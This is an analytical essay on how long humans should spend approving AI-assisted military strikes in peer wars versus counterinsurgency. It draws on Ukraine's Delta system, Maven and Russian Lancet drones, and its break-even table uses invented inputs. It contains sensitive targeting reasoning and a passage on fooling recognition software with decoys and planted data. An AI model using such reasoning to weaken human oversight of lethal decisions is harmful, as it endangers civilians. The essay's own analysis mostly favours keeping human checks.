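Most approval safeguards are policy, so a government can loosen them for one war and keep them for another. Some American officers want to loosen them for a high-intensity war against a peer, a state of comparable strength such as China or Russia. They would keep the longer checks for counterinsurgency, in which irregular fighters live among civilians.

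In a passage that Modirzadeh quotes, Pede and Hayden describe an armoured column attacking with infantry and warplanes while long-range fire lands behind the front and cyberattacks and jamming add confusion. Such an enemy presents thousands of targets at once, and its guns and launchers move within minutes. It may cut the links to higher headquarters, so a captain who has to ask a general for approval may get no answer. The commander loses soldiers with every delay. Most of the targets are tanks, guns and launchers, so a long check would seldom find a mistake. Modirzadeh finds similar reasoning in American doctrine for a war with China, which calls for speed and for junior commanders to make high-stakes decisions without waiting for approval from above.

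Each of these claims is true of part of a peer war. The war in Ukraine is the best evidence of how large that part is, because both armies have plenty of artillery, air defences and drones, although Russia is stronger.

### How fast Ukraine strikes

*Ukraine's Most Potent Weapon* (Méheut and Konovalova, 2026) describes a strike that began in an underground Ukrainian command post. The post uses Delta, Ukrainian software that combines drone video, radio intercepts and satellite images on one map. A frame flashed red on a screen around a Russian soldier running along a line of trees. A duty officer logged the soldier's coordinates, which marked his position on a map visible to every nearby unit. Within minutes, three attack drones were in the air. The first missed, so the officer sent the location and a video to drone teams from two other units.

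Nobody in this account asks a lawyer or a senior officer for approval. The only check seems to be that the duty officer and the drone pilots watch live video of the man. That is little scrutiny by the standards of an air campaign, but it has one advantage over written approval, since a pilot who sees something wrong can usually still steer away. The most likely mistake is also different, because the pilots have to worry about killing their own side. Delta puts an orange frame around figures when friend and foe are hard to tell apart.

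A battalion chief of staff said that it once took at least 20 minutes from the report of an enemy position to the first artillery rounds, and that it now takes three to five. This is one officer's estimate for artillery, although NV's *Ukraine cuts drone strike loop to 3–5 minutes* applies it to drones. The shorter time presumably includes whatever approval his battalion requires. Yaroslav Honchar, who co-founded the volunteer group that created Delta, recalls that in earlier years a target had often vanished before a chain of radio calls reached the guns. Neither army seems to have published how often targets escape today.

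If a launcher stays in place for 20 minutes on average, as in the earlier example, a strike that takes 20 minutes arrives in time for 37 percent of launchers, and one that takes four minutes for 82 percent. Adding a ten-minute review to the four minutes lowers the figure to 50 percent, so the force keeps less than a third of the improvement. Adding a one-minute check instead lowers it to 78 percent, which keeps about nine-tenths. People who want lighter checks for fleeting targets are right, because a long review uses up most of the gain once preparation is this fast.

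The number of targets is a weaker reason for lighter checks. Euromaidan Press' *Russo-Ukrainian war, day 1323* reports that Delta verified 130,000 Russian targets in two months, or about 2,100 a day. If a person spent ten minutes on each, 15 reviewers working at a time could cover the whole front, though some days would bring far more targets than average. The same outlet reports that Delta's AI detects equipment in 2.2 seconds, about one percent of a four-minute strike. Faster recognition can therefore save very little more time, because the rest is spent on human work, radio communication and the weapon's flight.

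People may run out of attention before they run out of time. *Borrow What Works* (Andreasen, 2026) describes an operator with thirty live video feeds on one dashboard, selected from a larger pool. An operator who divided an hour equally among them would watch each for two minutes. Somebody also has to choose the thirty, which raises Talbert's worry about omitted targets.

Russian delays have varied much more. Kaushal and Cranny-Evans (2026), in *The Evolution of Russia's Precision Strike*, a study for RUSI, report that Russian units routinely hit Ukrainian forces within minutes of finding them in the Donbas in 2014 and 2015. In 2022 some Ukrainian soldiers recalled a lag of nearly three hours, but in another case Russian fire hit a Ukrainian battery that was still setting up. The earlier method suited compact units in a small area full of sensors and failed on a much larger front. Russian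 gunners compensated with volume, and one journalist saw them fire 480 rockets at a single position. Kaushal and Cranny-Evans say the speed depended heavily on whether drones or radio direction-finding had located the target. Careful approval probably did not cause these delays, so a force that drops its checks does not necessarily become fast.

### Targets that stay put and weapons that run short

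Some of the most damaging strikes in Ukraine hit targets that staff had located in advance. Captured Russian maps showed the positions of Ukraine's 59th Brigade, and an early bombardment destroyed half its vehicles. Later in 2022, Ukraine used HIMARS, an American rocket launcher, to destroy Russian ammunition stores. The Russians had to spread out their remaining stocks, so their guns fired more slowly. Since then, Ukraine has sent drones as far as 1,200 miles into Russia to hit refineries and depots (Kakissis and Lytvynova, 2026, *Inside a secretive Ukrainian team launching deep drone strikes at Russia*). An approver could have spent a day on any of these targets without losing it, except perhaps the brigade, which would have scattered once the war began.

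A peer's air defences also make each attack more expensive. *Only 10% of Ukraine's deep strikes hit their targets* (Euromaidan Press, 2025), which relays research by RUSI, reports that Ukraine has to launch 100 to 150 drones, costing up to $80,000 each, for ten to get through. A single raid can therefore cost as much as $12 million. Attackers in Iran and Gaza could usually strike a building again the next day, but RUSI found that successful combined drone and missile attacks on Russia are "rarely repeatable". An hour of an analyst's time costs little compared with a raid on the wrong factory.

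Reviewers can also ask whether a target is worth the weapon. Russian forces fired three ballistic missiles at a Ukrainian reconnaissance platoon in 2022, by one account, and used an Iskander missile on a single howitzer. Both targets were military, so a reviewer checking only that would have approved them. Kaushal and Cranny-Evans call the first strike excessive and see signs of organisational chaos, but they add that Russia may have had few other precise weapons. A reviewer with a list of better targets might have saved the missiles for an airfield.

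### Casualties and broken links

Slower strikes can get more of the attacker's own soldiers killed. In June 2022 Russian artillery was killing up to 100 Ukrainian soldiers a day along the whole front, or about one every 14 minutes, and wounding up to 500. If Ukraine could have silenced every Russian gun at once, a ten-minute delay would have led to about one more Ukrainian death on average. Delay does more harm by letting guns escape, because a gun that gets away can go on firing for weeks.

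The average also doesn't show cases where a platoon loses a dozen men in those ten minutes. Troops under fire need an answer at once, so it makes sense to let their commander shoot back without outside approval. But that argument for lighter checks applies equally to a patrol in Afghanistan and a brigade in Estonia, because it depends on troops being under attack, which happens in both kinds of war.

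American officials expect China to disrupt or block communications in a war, which could leave commanders unable to send questions up or receive orders. Snake Island Institute's *Defense Tech Monthly Edition 11* attributes Russia's limited use of ground robots in Ukraine partly to communication problems and the loss of Starlink satellite service. To get around jamming, Russia has invested heavily in drones that trail a fibre-optic cable, which nobody can jam, the Kyiv Independent reports, though a 50-kilometre spool now costs about $2,500, up from $300. These cables connect pilots to drones, so they would not help a battalion reach its general.

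A broken communications link justifies letting someone nearby approve targets, but not with less care. It also cuts the battalion off from much of the AI, because Maven's advantage comes from combining many data sources. The unit is left with its own drones, what its soldiers can see, and the last target list it received. Because that list becomes more outdated every hour, a cut-off commander has more reason to check the target again before firing, and should usually have a drone or a scout who can do it in a minute.

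### Decoys and false data

Insurgents hide, but a state can also manufacture decoys. The Washington Post reported in August 2022 that Ukraine's wooden copies of HIMARS launchers had drawn at least ten Russian cruise missiles within a few weeks, according to a Ukrainian official. The official had reason to exaggerate, and neither side publishes a reliable count of the decoys it has hit. Talbert's example of Chinese exercises with dummy artillery suggests that China also trains to use decoys.

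Decoys are especially a problem for software, which does badly in conditions it was not trained for, as Maven did with tanks in snow. Jules Hurst, in an essay reprinted by the Modern War Institute in a 2025 collection, cites a 2019 paper in which an algorithm that easily recognised vehicles on a road made startling errors when they lay on their sides. An enemy can exploit this weakness and can also corrupt the data. Muhammedally and Mahanty (2022), in *The Human Factor*, an essay in the Texas National Security Review, warn that a peer could hack intelligence systems, jam signals and spread false information, and that forces would then depend on human sources and older methods.

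Whether a longer review helps depends on what the reviewer looks at. Decoys are built to look right from above, so ten more minutes with the same photograph may add nothing, while a different sensor might show in seconds that the engine is cold. A target's history can help too. Delta keeps one for each target, and an officer showed Méheut and Konovalova a howitzer's entry, which listed the date of the first sighting, the number of attacks and the units that made them. A gun that has survived four direct hits without burning or moving may well be a wooden decoy. Software can flag such a target before nomination without adding time.

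False data about buildings is more dangerous. An enemy could place a military radio in a block of flats so that the attacker's software identifies it as a headquarters, then film the strike. The approver would see a consistent file because the enemy had planted the evidence. The best protection is a second source that the enemy does not control, and finding one takes hours.

### How many civilians are near the fighting

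In his Articles of War essay, Mark Lattimer disputes the assumption, shared by lawyers on both sides of the American debate, that a bigger war will kill more civilians. He notes that the UN's estimate of civilian deaths in Russia's war on Ukraine, about 15,000, is shocking but lower than the tolls in Iraq and Afghanistan, even though many hundreds of thousands of soldiers have died. The front runs for 1,000 kilometres, mostly through thinly populated country. The UN count is probably too low, because its monitors have little access to occupied cities such as Mariupol, but the contrast is so large that it would remain after a correction.

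Lattimer argues that nearness to civilians matters more than scale. Insurgents embed themselves among the population, while few commanders would hide a large battlegroup there. He also cites Ukraine's recapture of the city of Kherson in 2022, when it cut Russian supply lines and so could fight away from the residents. On this view, a peer war would justify quicker checks over most of the front because there are fewer civilians there to hit by mistake.

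Muhammedally and Mahanty, who worked for the Center for Civilians in Conflict, an advocacy organisation, expect peer wars to reach cities. Most scenarios begin on the territory of an American ally, and the two writers ask what it would mean to reduce Tallinn or Taipei to rubble while defending it. They say American training centres still tend to assume that the inhabitants will have left. Their evidence comes from the campaign against Islamic State, which fought from large cities it held. A RAND study of the 2017 battle for Raqqa found that faster approval of dynamic strikes left less time to gather intelligence and made staff rely on unvetted reports from partner forces on the ground. It also found that staff often could not tell fighters from civilians, and that civilians died.

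This is the most direct evidence that quicker approval kills people in a city battle, but it doesn't isolate the effect of approval speed. The study also attributes the deaths to poor use of human sources, overreliance on aircraft and weak training of partners. The comparison of the two halves of Mosul has the same weakness. Fighting destroyed 26 percent of buildings in the east, where American and Iraqi forces held back their firepower, and 72 percent in the west. Islamic State used human shields and booby-trapped buildings, and the west included the crowded Old City, so looser rules explain only some of the difference.

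Another of their examples is an ammunition store, a type of target that is common in a peer war. An air strike in the same campaign hit one in Iraq, and the explosions that followed killed at least 85 civilians and injured more than 500. The assessment before the strike had not allowed for those explosions. The store was a lawful target, but it could not move, so taking half an hour to assess what would happen when the ammunition blew up would have lost no military advantage. HIMARS crews face the same question each time they aim at a depot near a town.

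The essay's main proposal is to adapt civilian protection to large wars before they start. Commanders would make protecting civilians a stated aim, staff would study how people live and move in likely battlefields, and units would train with civilians present. Nearly all of this happens before targets are nominated, so it barely affects the delay. In *Preparing for Civilian Harm Mitigation and Response in Large-Scale Combat Operations*, a study commissioned by the Pentagon, Lewis, Verleysen and colleagues (2024) concluded that "civilian harm mitigation does not equate to restraint". They also conceded that in wars of this scale, commands would probably have to assess harm in the aggregate instead of investigating each incident.

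Some lawyers reply that military necessity weighs more when the survival of a state is at stake. Muhammedally had already written in War on the Rocks that humanitarian considerations also weigh more when more civilians are at risk. Both points are right, so we can't tell from the size of the war how long an approver should spend on a particular building. Another reply is that fighting to the limit of the law shortens wars and so saves lives. Muhammedally and Mahanty say history hardly supports this, but they don't examine the historical cases.

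Longer checks are not simply left over from counterinsurgency. According to Lawfare, Doyle Hodges, a Navy officer who served during the 1999 air campaign over Kosovo, saw that a commander's judgement was not enough to approve a strike without a legal review. That war was against Yugoslavia, a state with an army and air defences, though not a peer of the United States.

Approval safeguards can't protect civilians when the people approving strikes want to hit them. CSIS's *Operational Fires in the Age of Punishment* argues that Russian missile and drone attacks increasingly serve to terrorise the population. Lattimer likewise says that most civilian victims of the Second World War died because governments set out to kill them. He expects the hard cases in a peer war to be about whether something like a power grid counts as a military target. Power stations don't move, so staff have time to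 debate that question.

### Whether an enemy will drop human approval

The Cipher Brief essay says that adversaries "may not accept the same ceiling" on speed that human approval sets. It presents this only as a possibility and quotes no Chinese or Russian plan to remove human approval.

The Chinese evidence is thin and points in a different direction. *Algorithmic Speed and The Future of Lethality*, by Virginia Watson of the Pentagon's Asia-Pacific security centre in Hawaii, summarises a 2021 study by the research organisation CNA. According to her summary, Chinese strategists who write about "intelligentized warfare" want AI in command systems, information processing and planning, and do not focus narrowly on autonomous weapons. They hope to understand a situation and act on it before the enemy can organise a response, which resembles what the Pentagon wants from Maven. The summary does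 not settle whether a person would approve each strike, and the Chinese writing is at least five years old.

China's ruling party, which places political officers beside its commanders, may have its own reasons to dislike software that attacks without permission, though this is a guess. Kahn and colleagues tested whether West Point cadets trust AI advice, but no public experiment seems to have done the same with Chinese officers.

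In practice, Russia usually pairs the Lancet, a drone that crashes into its target, with a reconnaissance drone that can stay up for four hours. The reconnaissance drone's operator keeps the target in view until the Lancet arrives, watches the strike, and orders another if it fails. Sometimes Lancets have hunted alone with their own cameras. By the end of 2023, Russian forces had also started using automated guidance for the last part of a flight. This is a real loss of control because a person can no longer abort in the final seconds, but in the usual arrangement somebody has already chosen the target.

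If an enemy does drop human approval, its advantage would be largest in duels, such as when two batteries are looking for each other and the first to fire survives. A minute matters there, so the side that keeps people in charge should use very short checks or approve attacks on firing enemy guns in advance. The enemy gains much less against a fixed target such as a bridge. Software that attacks whatever it recognises is also especially easy to fool with decoys such as wooden launchers, so a force facing such an enemy might gain more from building decoys than from removing its own reviewers.

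### Three targets in two wars

A simple calculation separates the effect of the war from the effect of the target. Let *f* be the share of nominations that are wrong, *c* the share of those wrong nominations that a check catches, and *d* the share of right targets that leave during the check. The check is worth making if a wrong strike does more than *d*(1 − *f*) / (*cf*) times as much harm as a good strike does good. This number is the break-even in the table, and a low break-even favours checking. The table assumes that checks of ten minutes or more catch 60 percent of wrong nominations, that one-minute checks catch 40 percent, and that reviewers never reject right targets. All the inputs are invented.

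| Target | Average stay | Wrong nominations | Length of check | Break-even |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mobile launcher, few decoys about | 20 minutes | 5% | 10 minutes | 12 |
| Mobile launcher, few decoys about | 20 minutes | 5% | 1 minute | 2.3 |
| Mobile launcher, many decoys about | 20 minutes | 30% | 10 minutes | 1.5 |
| Mobile launcher, many decoys about | 20 minutes | 30% | 1 minute | 0.3 |
| Insurgents meeting in an apartment block | 2 hours | 20% | 1 hour | 2.6 |
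| Brigade command post in the same block | 2 days | 20% | 1 hour | 0.14 |
| Man picked out from phone records, checked before anyone looks for him | Irrelevant | 10% | 1 hour | 0 |
| General thought to be at a known headquarters | 1 hour | 10% | 10 minutes | 2.3 |

A ten-minute review before striking a mobile missile launcher in open country is hard to justify in either war. If there are few decoys, the review is worthwhile only if the harm of a wrong strike is at least twelve times the benefit of a correct one. If there are many, the usual mistake is wasting a missile on a decoy, which seldom outweighs the benefit of destroying a real launcher, so the review is still not justified. A one-minute check is easily justified. If the launcher stands between houses, a mistake may kill a family, and the harm could more plausibly reach twelve times the benefit.

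A longer check loses fewer targets in counterinsurgency than in peer war, because a drone that nobody shoots down can follow the launcher when it leaves. Peer war also involves a nuclear risk that counterinsurgency does not, because some launchers, such as Russia's Iskander, can carry nuclear warheads. Kaushal and Cranny-Evans report that Russian thinking treats limited nuclear use as probable in a regional war. A government might therefore let only a senior officer approve strikes on these launchers, and accept that some will escape.

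Contrary to the usual argument, a command post in an apartment block allows more time for checks when the enemy is a peer army. Insurgent commanders meet for an evening and leave, while an army brigade has to lay cables, set up radios and guard the door, so it stays for days. The same hour of review loses 39 percent of the insurgents and 2 percent of the brigades. Checking is also more useful against a peer because a peer can fake a headquarters.

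In a war against a peer, the approver must still ask whether the expected civilian deaths would be excessive, although striking a brigade headquarters can justify more harm than striking a few gunmen. Civilian deaths do more political damage in counterinsurgency. A commander quoted in the Government of Canada's *Understanding Risks and Mitigating Civilian Harm in Urban Operations* says that in wars "where the real battles are for legitimacy", even lawful civilian deaths can badly damage the mission. The review may therefore be worthwhile in both kinds of war, although it means losing more targets in counterinsurgency. Milburn (2026), in *Gaza and the Conduct of Urban War*, accepts that armies fighting in cities do face embedded enemies and imperfect intelligence, but writes that they often use these conditions as an excuse.

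When the target is a named individual, the doubt in counterinsurgency is usually about who he is. Staff can settle that before they look for him, as with the names that Lavender marked, so the break-even is zero. In a peer war the obvious named target is a general, whose identity is public, so checking it is pointless. Staff need to know whether he is in the building now, and even a ten-minute check is a fairly serious delay because he may leave.

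But a peer war also puts other people on target lists. Lattimer asks whether governments will label an enemy's civilian leaders and police as terrorists and attack them. The status of a drone designer or an official in an occupied town is as doubtful as that of the man in the phone records. Reviewers should spend the same hour on the evidence, whichever army uses the software.

Writers who disagree about much else also sort decisions by their stakes. Americans for Responsible Innovation would let commanders set longer minimum review times where civilians are dense, the effects are hard to reverse or the kind of target is ambiguous. Hurst would leave an algorithm unsupervised only if its mistakes do little harm or people can undo or limit them. The Cipher Brief essay, which makes the strongest case for speed, also calls for different rules for reversible and irreversible actions.

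The kind of war still matters because it affects how long a drone can watch, how much political damage a lawful but deadly strike does, how likely decoys are and whether a strike could provoke a nuclear response. A peer war also involves many more launchers and guns in empty fields, so average checking times would fall even if the rule for each kind of target stayed the same. But some of these effects favor lighter checks and others favor heavier ones, so an approver cannot decide whether to spend one minute or sixty just from knowing that the war is against a peer.

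### The case for one rule

Someone who prefers a single rule for the whole war can accept all this and still object that a rule that varies by target will not work under fire. Such a rule requires sorting the targets, and in AI target generation the software does the sorting. If it labels a school bus as a launcher, the bus gets only the one-minute check because of the very mistake that the check should catch. Officers under pressure will also find that calling a target "mobile" speeds up the queue. And tired people fall back on what they have practised, as the Field Artillery Professional Bulletin warns, so the simplest rule may be the only one they still follow after the first week.

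That is a serious argument, and it can support long checks as well as short ones. A campaigner might want long checks everywhere for fear that every exception will grow, while a general might want short ones for fear of hesitation.

Either of them still has to classify the war. Russia called its invasion of Ukraine a "special military operation", and Kaushal and Cranny-Evans say that this classification affected the assumptions behind its first use of precision weapons. By Russia's own definitions, it was fighting a local war. Misclassifying a war affects every strike until somebody corrects the mistake, rather than the single strike that results from misidentifying a truck. Wars also change, so an army that defeats a peer's brigades may find itself among hostile townspeople a month later, with rules it wrote for tank columns.

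A force can make sorting by target simpler and harder to abuse by allowing the short check only for a few kinds of equipment, in areas that staff have already marked as empty of civilians, and only when a live picture or a second sensor supports the label. Everything else, including every building and every named person, would get the longer check. A bus mislabeled as military equipment would then get the short check only if the second source was also wrong and the bus was in one of the marked areas. Army commanders already approve a list of priority targets with a detection standard for each kind, and that list could also give the length of the check.
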